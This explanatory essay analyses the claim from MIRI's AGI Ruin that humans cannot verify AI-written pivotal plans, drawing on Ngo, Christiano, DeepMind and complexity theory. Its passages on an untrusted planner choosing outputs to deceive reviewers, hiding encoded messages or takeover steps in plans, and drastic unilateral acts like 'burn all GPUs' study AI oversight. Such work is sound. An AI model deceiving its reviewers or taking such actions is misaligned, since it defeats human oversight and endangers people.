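# The claim that any plan humans can verify is one humans could already carry out unaided

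## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

One proposal for using a very capable AI safely is to let it write plans and do nothing else. People read the plans and act only on the ones they approve, so nobody has to trust the AI, or *planner*. A company might use a brilliant engineer of doubtful character in the same way, by checking every drawing before building from it.

A well-known objection to having humans verify an AI's plans is that this cannot yield anything decisive. If people understand a plan well enough to verify it, it gives them no new power, and they could have acted without the AI. A plan that does give them new power must rely on something they don't understand, so they can't verify it. The objection's slogan form is that any plan humans can verify is one they could already have carried out unaided.

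The claim involves three activities that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech. *Finding* a plan means coming up with it. *Checking* it means establishing that the proposed plan works and does no unacceptable harm. *Carrying it out* means doing what it says, with the labour, money, time and consent required. *Unaided* means without AI help in any of these activities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stated the objection most sharply in June 2022. He was writing about one kind of plan, using an AI to stop everyone else from building one that kills humanity, and he took his key terms from the way MIRI had framed that problem for years.

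### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

MIRI is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Its researchers expect AGI to be extremely dangerous unless its builders solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to aim at what its operators want. The *acute risk period* is the time when someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term more broadly to include any time when people can destroy all of civilization, for instance by nuclear war.

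In a strategy statement published with its year-end fundraiser, MIRI (2017) argued that this period has to end before much else can go well. In its view, a good long-run future depends on careful decisions, and people cannot make irreversible decisions carefully while a catastrophe may be only years away. Ending the danger would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was to have AGI systems do a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. It wanted developers to aim for an aligned system with "the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period", because it expected each further capability to make alignment harder.

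The action such a system would perform is called a *pivotal act*. In the debate over checkable plans, the term means an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects by preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. *Pivotal act*, an article on the former alignment website Arbital, gives a more general definition that doesn't specify the means: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

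The entry is meant to restrict the term, though its definition sounds broad. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count, because they would leave the alignment problem unchanged. Raising the probability of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but still not pivotal. Human intelligence enhancement might count if it made the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than anyone else. So might a limited AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, but they would have decades or centuries to work on it unhurried. A world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

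The same page describes an AI confined so tightly that it can output only formal proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. A machine verifies each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Few outputs could be checked more thoroughly, but according to Arbital, nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. The device would help mathematics, which might help alignment research, but only as one contribution among many. The entry adds that if a reader thought of a cleverer use, MIRI would treat the device as a high research priority.

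The word "pivotal" has changed its meaning, which can mislead readers of older texts. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), dates the Arbital write-up to 2015. He remembers hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, and says it spread rapidly once MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. He thinks most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. The term originally included disasters, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event because it settled the outcome. Researchers then found that they had no clear way to refer to only the events that secured a good outcome, and since late 2021 they have used the word for good events only. Wrecking the world is presumably much easier than securing it, so the difficulty of the easiest pivotal event depends greatly on which meaning is used.

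A *weak pivotal act* (Yudkowsky's phrase is "pivotal weak act") is a pivotal act done with an AI too weak to be dangerous. If one existed, humanity could end the acute risk period without first solving the hardest parts of alignment. Using an AI whose every plan humans review looks like a way to carry one out.

### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's 2022 statement is part of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. The argument about plans appears in items 6, 7 and 30, and rests on items 4 and 5. In item 4, he argues that nobody can solve the problem by choosing not to build AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In item 5, he argues that building something harmless doesn't solve the problem either. His example is a sponge, which is safe but would not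 stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

From this he concludes, in item 6, that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for some very large task that prevents the others from building an unaligned one. His usual example is using self-replicating nanomachines to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and says that every real candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable to discuss. Critics dispute the need for any single act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many people and institutions should bring about a turn toward safety through many acts, which would require more coordination but perhaps less extreme risk-taking.

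In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that weak pivotal acts exist. Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be weak enough to be *passively safe*, meaning harmless because it lacks the ability to do harm. The act must be strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And there must be some reason why people cannot do it today without the AI. Yudkowsky thinks nothing meets all three conditions because the obstacle is other people. The actors who would have to stop are unwilling to, and they are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. He argues that breaking this deadlock takes a system that can do things its operators could not have figured out and were not close to figuring out, and that no system that powerful is passively safe. People had searched for an exception, and he thinks they found none because none exists.

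Item 30 applies this to the planner whose work humans inspect. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A pivotal act that people cannot already perform will make use of things the AI has worked out about the world and they have not. At the very least, the AI knows that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want.
2. People who lack that knowledge cannot use their own understanding to work out all the results of the sequence.
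3. Suppose that they could, and that they fully understood every effect of the AI's actions before it acted. Then the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. Nobody could give the same guarantee even about an unaligned human who was as smart as the reader and was trying to fool them.
4. So no output of an AGI is pivotal, humanly checkable, and usable to save the world safely but only after checking.

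He calls such an output another form of the weak pivotal act that does not exist. An AI that writes world-saving plans need not be weak, but like the weak AI of item 7, it is supposed to be safe without being aligned. The weak AI's safety would come from its lack of ability, and the plan-writing AI's from human review.

Items 29 and 36 give the background to step 2. In item 29 Yudkowsky observes that an AI's outputs pass through the real world, a huge domain that nobody fully knows, before they have consequences. In item 36 he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study a correct drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses regularities of nature that they have not discovered.

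He also writes in the preamble that the whole list is about what people are on course to manage in practice, in time and on the first try that matters, not about what is impossible in principle. He would settle for a powerful AGI that did the pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### The 2021 conversation with Ngo

Yudkowsky had made the argument nine months earlier, in a September 2021 chat-channel debate about alignment with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. MIRI published the log that November. Near the start, Yudkowsky predicts that, in the best case, there will be a window of three months to two years in which very few actors have AGI, and that somebody must use it to prevent the world's destruction. He says of the act this would take that "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". As far as he can tell, there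 is no such act that humans could do by themselves.

Three days later Ngo asked about a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read, without acting on them. Yudkowsky doubted that passing the plans through a human makes much difference. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, its safety does not depend on whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

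Ngo then suggested a planner that outputs only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied with a one-line computer program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is high-level and safe. He asked what better output Ngo had in mind and why, if people could follow the plan, it was so hard to find that they had not made it themselves. He argued that if the plan was hard to find, the planner was dangerous because it had to understand and steer through many complicated facts about reality, and that if the plan was easy to find, it could not save the world. Ngo said he had no particular plan in mind at that point and was trying to understand more clearly how such systems think.

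Ngo did have some candidates from an earlier document. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky thought that countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He added that the AI was not doing much in this story anyway, and asked, "why not go do this now, if it's possible?" He then asked readers not to try it, because it backfires badly. His objection is partly that countries would not consent, so "possible" covers more than knowing what to do. Ngo's other candidate was to give key decision-makers arguments or demonstrations compelling enough to make them hold back AI progress. Yudkowsky classed that as superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

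Ngo had opened the debate with another proposal, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be a more dangerous task to give an AI than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

### Where the slogan and the original wording differ

The slogan covers any plan, while item 30 is about pivotal outputs. Item 30 doesn't cover a new drug or a better bridge, even if an AI designed it. Yudkowsky accepted that some checkable outputs could be valuable, and he gave an example in his conversation with Ngo. Suppose a machine-readable proof of one theorem only mildly beyond human reach would immediately save the world, say because aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for it. He said there would then be a "plausible though not certain road" to survival, and he would switch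 to that line of research at once. People could check such a proof by machine even though they had not managed to produce it, but he objected that no real pivotal act is like this.

Yudkowsky also sets a higher standard of understanding than ordinary checking requires. In item 30 he speaks of fully understanding *all* the effects of an action sequence before it starts, while an ordinary check only needs to show that the plan works and does no unacceptable harm. Doctors approve a treatment on that basis without tracing everything it does in the body.

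Yudkowsky also considers who wrote the plan. The comparison in item 30 is with an unaligned human who is as smart as the reader and is trying to fool them, and item 31 adds that an AI aware of its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive. His worry is therefore *false acceptance*, the approval of a flawed or harmful plan, when someone capable has worked to get it approved. The slogan leaves out this deceptive author, so it would apply equally to a plan from an honest source.

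The verbs also differ, since item 7 is about what people can *go and do* and item 30 is about plans they would not be able to *make*. The slogan combines the two, so that being able to check a plan implies having been able to carry it out. It leaves out whether anyone would have thought of the plan, which can matter a great deal, as Yudkowsky's own preamble shows. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He does not discuss how they would check the book, but it would be decisive, and its readers could use it without having been able to write it.

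Critics have made two main replies. The first, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in response to Yudkowsky's list, is that finding a plan is often much harder than checking it, so people may be able to verify plans they would never have come up with. The second is that AI can supply speed, scale and cheap labour, which could make a plan feasible even if it contains no new insight.

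## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Both replies deny that people who can check a plan could therefore have carried it out themselves. Yudkowsky never set out the slogan as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it by writing down what would have to be true for each step to lead to the next:

1. People can verify a plan only if they understand why it works and what it will do.
2. If they understand a plan that well, they already had the knowledge it relies on.
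3. If they already had that knowledge, they could have come up with the plan.
4. If they could have come up with the plan, they could have carried it out.
5. So any plan that people can verify is one they could have carried out unaided.
6. People could not have carried out a pivotal act unaided.
7. So no plan that people can verify is a pivotal act.

The argument is valid, but its premises have problems. Anyone who accepts lines 1 to 4 and line 6 must also accept line 5, which is the slogan, and line 7, which is the conclusion that matters for using a planner safely.

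Line 1 is too strong as a general rule, because people often verify things by trying them. Someone from the thirteenth century who couldn't understand Yudkowsky's air conditioner drawing could still feel the cold air from a working machine. A pivotal act rarely allows this kind of check. In item 11 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, if only because other people will notice. Line 1 becomes more plausible when people can run a plan only once, because they have to judge it beforehand.

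The word "already" in line 2 is unjustified, because people may learn what they need by reading the plan. Item 30 has the same gap. It describes what people know before they see the plan, but they may know much more after reading it, hearing the AI's explanation and running whatever tests they can.

Lines 3 and 4 treat finding a plan, checking it and carrying it out as if they were equally difficult.

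### Three costs and a budget

Let F be the cost of finding a plan without AI, C the cost to people of checking it once they have it, and E the cost of carrying it out without AI. Let B be the budget, meaning everything people can afford to spend, including the time left before the deadline. These costs come in several currencies, such as hours, money and political consent, so "F ≤ B" means that the search stays within every limit at once. For the slogan to be true, the following has to hold for every plan:

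**C ≤ B implies F ≤ B and E ≤ B.**

The definitions don't guarantee this, because F, C and E are the resources needed for three different activities. The claim actually needs a slightly stronger condition, F + C + E ≤ B, because people acting unaided must do all three within the same budget.

The implication holds when checking a plan takes at least as much work as finding it and carrying it out. The usual way to check the total of a long column of figures is to add it up again, which takes as much work as finding the total did. A cook who wants to know whether a new recipe works has to cook it, so the check includes carrying out the plan. A defender of the claim would need to show that every plan people can verify is like this.

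A combination lock is a counterexample. Suppose it has a billion combinations and each try takes five seconds. Trying them all would take about 158 years, and a searcher would need half that on average. With a budget of one year of nonstop trying, a searcher could test about 6.3 million combinations and would have a 0.6% chance of finding the right one. Checking a combination that someone else supplies takes five seconds, and carrying out the plan means pulling the door open. Checking (C) and execution (E) therefore take a tiny fraction of the budget (B), while finding the combination (F) can take up to 158 times the budget. Someone who is given the combination can fully check it and open a lock that they would be unlikely to open alone within the year.

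The lock example also helps with item 28 of MIRI's list, where Yudkowsky says that people cannot mentally check all the possibilities a smarter AI examines. Nobody could review a billion lock combinations either, but people need to review the rejected options only if the task is to find the best plan. To approve a plan that is good enough, they need to check only that plan.

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seem to have taken roughly this view. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they rated each item on Yudkowsky's list. Item 28 was among those they agreed with most, and item 30 was among the most controversial. The document includes only two comments on item 30. Both disagree with it, one on the grounds that verification is easier than generation and the other because of an objection to the idea of a pivotal act. Some of the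 eight rated short summaries rather than Yudkowsky's own text, and the summary of item 30, "No humanly checkable output is powerful enough to save the world", leaves out his qualification about safety.

Christiano objects along the same lines in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that humans couldn't verify an AI's proposals for pivotal acts "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He appeals to practical experience in research and development, where he thinks verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain. In the notation used here, he thinks C is usually far below F. He offers this view mostly without argument, as he says of his whole list of disagreements, but complexity theory makes it precise for some kinds of problem.

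A plan can also be easy to find and check but require more labour than people can supply. An engineer could think of "Inspect every bridge in the country by Friday" and approve it in a minute, but there aren't enough inspectors to do it. An AI that supplied the missing labour would make the plan feasible without improving it. Christiano expects AI systems to transform the world through their high speed and low cost well before they need a superhuman understanding of much of it.

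However, making plans easier to find doesn't make them easier to check. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes companies whose AI systems write thousands of lines of code in minutes, more than any individual can realistically audit, and says the companies often ship the code anyway. Here C exceeds the budget. The slogan doesn't apply to such cases, because it covers only plans that people can check, but they do limit how much anyone can gain from a planner.

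### What "could" means

The word "could" appears in lines 5 and 6, and the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both. It is hard to find a meaning that makes both lines true.

If "could" means *could in principle*, with unlimited time and a check that never errs, people could find any checkable plan by writing out every possible text, shortest first, and checking each one. The number of possible 2,000-character pages in a 30-symbol alphabet has 2,955 digits, so nobody will ever do this, but it would eventually work. With unlimited labour, money and cooperation, people could also carry the plan out. The slogan is therefore trivially true on this reading, but it doesn't show what an AI would add in practice. Line 6 also loses its support, because Yudkowsky's case is only about what people can manage in practice.

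On another reading, "could" means *could before the deadline*. Yudkowsky mostly has in mind a period of six months to two years before a rival destroys the world. Line 6 then becomes plausible, because there may be no pivotal act that people can both devise and complete in that time. But the slogan becomes false as a general rule. The lock is a counterexample, and so is any other plan that people can check in time but could not have found in time. A shorter deadline leaves fewer plans that people could have found for themselves, which makes line 6 more plausible but line 5 less so.

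The blogger thezvi, in *On AGI Ruin*, agrees with most of Yudkowsky's list but is least convinced by the deadline, the claim that five more groups will be able to build AGI within two years of the first. He thinks the leader might have an insight that doesn't leak or occur to anyone else, or might be much more competent than its rivals. He adds that this would extend the deadline but not remove it. More time would let people find more plans unaided, which supports the slogan, but it would also raise the chance that one of those plans is a pivotal act.

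"Could" is also ambiguous about politics. If it means "could, given what other people are actually willing to do", then people can understand a plan perfectly well and still be unable to carry it out, because others will refuse. For example, in a comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay from LessWrong's review of its 2022 posts, Yudkowsky recommends that humanity "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". People can assess that proposal without an AI's help, and the main thing missing is agreement to stop. Plans like this refute the claim, but they do little to support the case for an AI planner, since checking a plan does not make anyone consent to it.

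The word "could" could instead mean *could if everyone agreed*. The slogan then looks much more plausible for political plans, but line 6 is plainly false, because people could avoid the danger by all declining to build AGI. Yudkowsky asked Ngo why nobody was already monitoring AI projects if that was possible, pressing him to say what the AI would contribute. One possible answer is that it would help win consent. A member of the DeepMind team gave this as a reason for rejecting item 5, writing that narrow AI could help humans cooperate.

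Some critics reject line 6 even with the deadline and the politics left in. thezvi writes that human thinking is "not exactly safe" either, and sees no particular reason why people couldn't perform some pivotal act on their own. According to a comment in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, humans, rather than an AGI, could do what is needed to end the acute risk period. If these critics are right, a checkable plan could be decisive even if the slogan were true, because some plans that people can carry out unaided could be decisive.

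The claim is true but trivial if "could" means "could in principle". The premise that people can't perform a pivotal act unaided is plausible only if it means they couldn't do so under real deadlines and real politics. Someone who overlooks this change in meaning can accept both statements without noticing that they don't fit together.

### How much understanding approval requires

Approving a plan takes less than the full understanding of its effects that item 30 requires. People often don't need a complete list of effects to rule out the unacceptable ones, because a limit can exclude a whole class of harms, including ones nobody thought of. For example, a company that gives a contractor a payment card with a $5,000 limit doesn't need to foresee every purchase to know that the card cannot bankrupt it.

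The lock is also a counterexample to item 30's inference that an AI whose actions people fully understand must be much weaker than they are in that domain. A person given the combination understands every effect of dialling it, but whoever supplied it knew something that person had no practical way of discovering. Yudkowsky's comparison with an unaligned human raises the separate question of how far people can rely on a check when the plan's author may be deceiving them.

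His worry about effects applies much more strongly to pivotal plans than to ordinary ones. A plan that stops every AI developer on Earth must have worldwide effects, which are difficult to limit tightly. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one person strongly agreed with item 29, that people can't judge an AI's output by inspecting it, because in many important domains the consequences are hard to observe or to trace back to a cause. Another mostly agreed, but thought reviewers might be able to evaluate the AI's reasoning instead.

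*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is sceptical of one way of doing that, *factored cognition*, in which people break a large task into small steps and have a different person check each one. This works for a formal proof, because fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. But the review argues that most reasoning isn't like a formal proof. People run experiments, build models to explain the results, and use those models to decide what to do or think next. To judge a complex informal argument, a reader may first have to learn what is practically a new language, and nobody can learn it from one small piece. If so, C includes the effort of learning that language, and people cannot reduce that effort much by dividing up the work.

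The essay also defends caution about whatever the check leaves out, using an argument it attributes to Yudkowsky. If engineers forget something important when designing a rocket, the mistake is much more likely to make it explode than to make it unusually fuel-efficient. A good future for humanity is a similarly narrow target, so a plan's unexamined effects are more likely to be harmful than helpful.

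These are good reasons to think that C is high for pivotal plans, and perhaps above the budget for most of them. They support the claim that few pivotal plans can pass an adequate check. They don't show that humans could already carry out unaided any plan they can verify, because a plan whose C exceeds the budget isn't one that humans can verify.

### The version that survives

The strongest claim left after these corrections is that people can check some plans they could not have found or carried out in time, but none of these plans is both pivotal and safe to approve when nobody trusts its author. This claim is narrower than the slogan. It is consistent with the lock example and any number of useful inventions, and it is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in item 30.

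The claim is empirical. "Pivotal" is defined by how much a plan changes and "checkable" by how easily people can assess it, and neither definition implies anything about the other. A plan for an embargo can change the course of a war and still fit on two pages. Whether any plan can be pivotal, checkable and safe to approve depends on facts about technology, governments and AI systems. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists several of these questions among the main points of disagreement. They include how powerful a plan has to be to save the world, and whether cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to achieve it. Another is whether AI systems will become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception.

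A single example would refute the narrower claim that survives, but analyzing its wording can't prove it. Christiano's appeal to research and development is direct evidence against the slogan. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim, because most experience with research and development comes from work that isn't pivotal, by people who are mostly trying to get things right.

Christiano also thinks that looking for a single pivotal act is a mistake. He expects aligned AI systems to reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively. To illustrate, if each contribution removed 5% of the remaining risk, fourteen of them would cut the risk by just over half, though none would be pivotal. In that case, people could make themselves much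 safer by approving one modest plan after another, even if the surviving claim were true.

The DeepMind team mostly took a similar view. Item 6, on the need for a pivotal act, was among the items they disagreed with most. They accepted that the acute risk period has to end, but not that a small group must end it with one discrete, unilateral action. This also affected their ratings of item 7, where one person agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts, but only if the term means a discrete, powerful act of that kind. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is also somewhat critical of the term and proposes "AI defense system" instead, which leaves open what form the protection takes. But its author still thinks the system would need an aligned AI capable enough to run it. Changing the name doesn't show that checked plans from an unaligned AI would be enough.

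### Nobody has named a counterexample

Yudkowsky also argues that people have searched for a weak pivotal act and found none. He thinks this counts against checkable pivotal outputs too.

thezvi considers this weak evidence, for two reasons. People who had a good idea might keep it to themselves, as he says he would. And the people searching share the same blind spots, so many failures may tell us little more than a few. Yudkowsky's own reluctance to discuss real candidates gives some support to the first point. When the people most interested in a question keep their ideas to themselves, a lack of published ones is not very informative.

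An example with invented numbers shows how much the blind spots matter. Suppose that a suitable plan has a 50% chance of existing and that, if it exists, each of a hundred searchers has a 3% chance of finding and publishing it. If they search independently, the chance that they all miss an existing plan is about 5%, and their failure should lower the chance that one exists from 50% to about 5%. But if they think so much alike that they amount to only five independent searchers, the chance that they all miss it is about 86%, and their failure should lower the chance that one exists only to about 46%. The same failure to find a plan can therefore be strong or very weak evidence that none exists, depending on how varied and how open the search was.

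A further difficulty is that human searchers would be expected to miss any plan that people could not have found in time, so their failure to find one is little evidence that none exists. Someone who has failed to guess a lock's combination after a week has learned almost nothing about whether the lock can be opened. But this is no reason to believe that a suitable plan exists, and people who intend to rely on a planner need such a reason. Even thezvi mostly agrees that the only known pivotal acts require a powerful AGI, and merely hopes there is a path that nobody has found yet.

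People's failure to name a plan is stronger evidence that none exists when the plan would be easy to think of and hard only to carry out, because they could name such a plan without help. Critics do propose candidates of this kind, such as stronger restrictions on AI development or much faster alignment research, and people disagree about whether these would be enough.

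## When is checking a plan easier than finding it?

Checking a lock's combination is much easier than finding it, but one example doesn't show how common such cases are. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve, gives exact definitions of finding and checking. Its results mostly support Christiano's view that people can recognise a solution that works, but they are much less encouraging about whether people can establish that a plan has no hidden harms.

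### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists study how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so numbers ten times as long need a hundred times the work. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. The first kind of growth is polynomial and the second is exponential. Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that theorists generally call an algorithm efficient if some polynomial limits its running time. He concedes that this rule counts an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient and one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient, even though the second would be much faster in practice. But the rule has matched practical experience often enough that theorists are comfortable with it.

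*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a short *certificate*, extra information that lets an efficient algorithm confirm the answer. A certificate may be very hard to find, and nothing passes the check when the correct answer is "no". If the question is whether a large sudoku has a solution, the certificate is a correctly filled grid.

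The standard example is a logical formula. Suppose someone has to set 100 switches on or off while obeying 400 rules, each of the form "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 58 is on". There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, ways to set the switches. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. To check one proposed setting, the computer looks up 1,200 switch positions, which takes a few millionths of a second. A person with a pencil who spent five seconds on each lookup would finish in under two hours.

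Real programs often do far better than brute force because they discard whole blocks of settings as soon as a few choices break a rule. They usually settle a formula with 100 variables in well under a second. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, settled one with 3,745 variables in about two days on 800 processor cores. The number of possible settings for that formula has 1,128 digits, so a huge number of options doesn't prove that a solution is hard to find. Some formulas are still hard in practice, and nobody knows a method that is efficient for all of them.

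If P equalled NP, anyone who could efficiently check solutions to a problem could also efficiently find them. Aaronson compares this to everybody who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. He reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, although nobody has proved it. Kurt Gödel considered the consequences of efficient proof-finding in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that a machine that could find proofs of n symbols in about n² steps could take over mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

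The claim that people could already carry out any plan they can verify assumes that anyone who can check a plan can also find it, which is much like assuming P = NP. Anyone who thinks P and NP differ has good reason to doubt the claim as a general rule. But complexity theory describes how the work grows in the hardest cases as problems get larger, so it doesn't prove that any particular plan was beyond human ability.

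John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people conclude too much from the theory of P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are hard to solve. That would cast doubt on the claim, which also covers only checkable plans, but it wouldn't show that the plans people care about are easy to check.

### Showing that nothing goes wrong

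It is much harder to show that *no* setting of the 100 switches obeys all the rules. One failed setting doesn't show that the rest fail, and nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that they all do. Questions such as "Does every setting break a rule?" belong to the class *co-NP*. A "no" is easy to confirm with one working setting, but a "yes" may be hard to confirm.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek studied a problem in which one answer is easy to check and the other is hard. They asked whether it is possible to divide the whole numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible up to n = 7,824, and a computer can check a correct division in a second. It is impossible for 7,825, and their proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes.

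Checking such a proof can take more processor time than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later test of a formally verified checker, one that has been mathematically proved correct. Solving the problem again took 508 processor-days. Converting the resulting proof into a suitable format took another 871, and running the checker on the proof's million parts took 2,608. Checking took about five times as much processor time as solving, excluding the conversion.

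A reviewer of a plan faces both kinds of question. The claim that the plan achieves X can resemble the claim about 7,824, if one good demonstration settles it. The claim that the plan hides no harm resembles the claim about 7,825, because proving it requires ruling out every chain of events that leads to disaster, while finding one such chain is enough to refute it.

A commenter on Wentworth's argument made much the same comparison, using the example of a plan that might contain a secretly encoded dangerous message. The commenter suggested that an even harder class, *PSPACE*, is the better comparison for deciding whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about games are of this type, because a good opening move has to work against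 every reply, and against every reply to the move after that. A pivotal act has the same structure because it must stop other groups from building a dangerous AI whatever they try next, so even the claim that the plan achieves X is a claim about a vast number of possible responses.

These are only comparisons, because nobody can write out a plan's effects on the world as a formula. And some claims that something doesn't exist do have short proofs. For example, 31 dominoes can't cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. There are too many arrangements to check by hand, but each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. If some plans have similarly short arguments for their safety, a planner could make its work much easier to approve by choosing them.

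### What questioning adds

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares using a certificate to reading a proof in a book, because the reader can't ask the author anything. In an *interactive proof*, the checker, called the *verifier*, has limited time but can ask questions and toss coins. An untrusted *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to do this whenever the statement is true, and no prover can do it when the statement is false, except with a small probability.

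A colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person shows the friend the balls, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees a difference will always be right. If the balls look identical to the friend, each answer is a guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty right answers, the colour-blind person can be nearly certain of a difference they cannot see, without having to trust the friend.

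The same trick works on a mathematical problem that *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) uses as an example. The prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one network, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which of the two it came from. The prover can answer reliably only if the networks differ in structure.

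In theory, being able to question the prover greatly expands what a verifier can check. As *Quantum Proofs* (2016) recounts, computer scientists have proved that the problems with efficient interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP, so a powerful enough prover could convince a verifier that no setting of the 100 switches works, even if no short written certificate exists.

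This counts against the idea that checkers can confirm only what they could work out themselves. But questioning helps people check a plan only where they can state exactly what they want to know. The verifier with the networks has a precise definition of "different", while nobody has a comparable definition of "does no unacceptable harm". Researchers use AI critics and debates to study the separate problem of whether informal questioning can also protect people from a deceptive planner.

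### Christiano's examples from research

In research and development, which Christiano appeals to in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the questions are mostly informal. A reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields. Christiano replied with several, while noting that he had personal experience of only a small number of fields:

- **Papers.** Recognising a good paper in computer science is easier than writing one. Even in areas that nobody has formalised yet, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Machine learning papers often don't contain enough data to judge, but readers can replicate the work or inspect the code.
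- **Software.** Checking that a programmer has done good work is easier than doing it, provided that the checker can use the program, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests.
- **Physics theories.** Confirming that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is easier than inventing either theory. Checking how the results from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim is easier than designing and building the collider.
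- **Chips.** Testing whether a graphics processor or a quantum computer is any good is much easier than making one. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of judging a design and manufacturing process, though he has less experience of that.

He also thinks it holds in philosophy, futurism and alignment research, but admits that the evidence there is less objective and that other people's intuitions differ.

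The physics theories are his best evidence against the slogan. Thousands of physicists could test general relativity once Einstein had published it, but very few people could have come up with it. The collider and the chips are less direct evidence, because he compares checking them with building them, which includes carrying out the plan as well as finding it. His examples also give the checker a lot of help. The programmer explains the code and writes tests, the experimenter shares the data, and the buyer can switch on the chip. Checking would be much harder for someone with only a written design and a short deadline.

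### A program that certainly stops

Wentworth offers a case where finding is easier than checking. Some computer programs eventually stop, or *halt*, while others run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since an empty program halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single computer procedure can correctly check, for every program, whether it halts.

Commenters objected that whoever wrote the program has not supplied any proof. In complexity theory, verification means checking an answer together with its certificate. Someone who asks for a program *and* a proof that it halts can send back anything whose proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter gave the example of two 300-digit primes, which a computer can multiply in a fraction of a second. Someone given only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, because they would probably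 have to factor it, and no known method is fast enough for a well-chosen number of that size. If they are also given the two primes as a certificate, they can confirm it almost at once.

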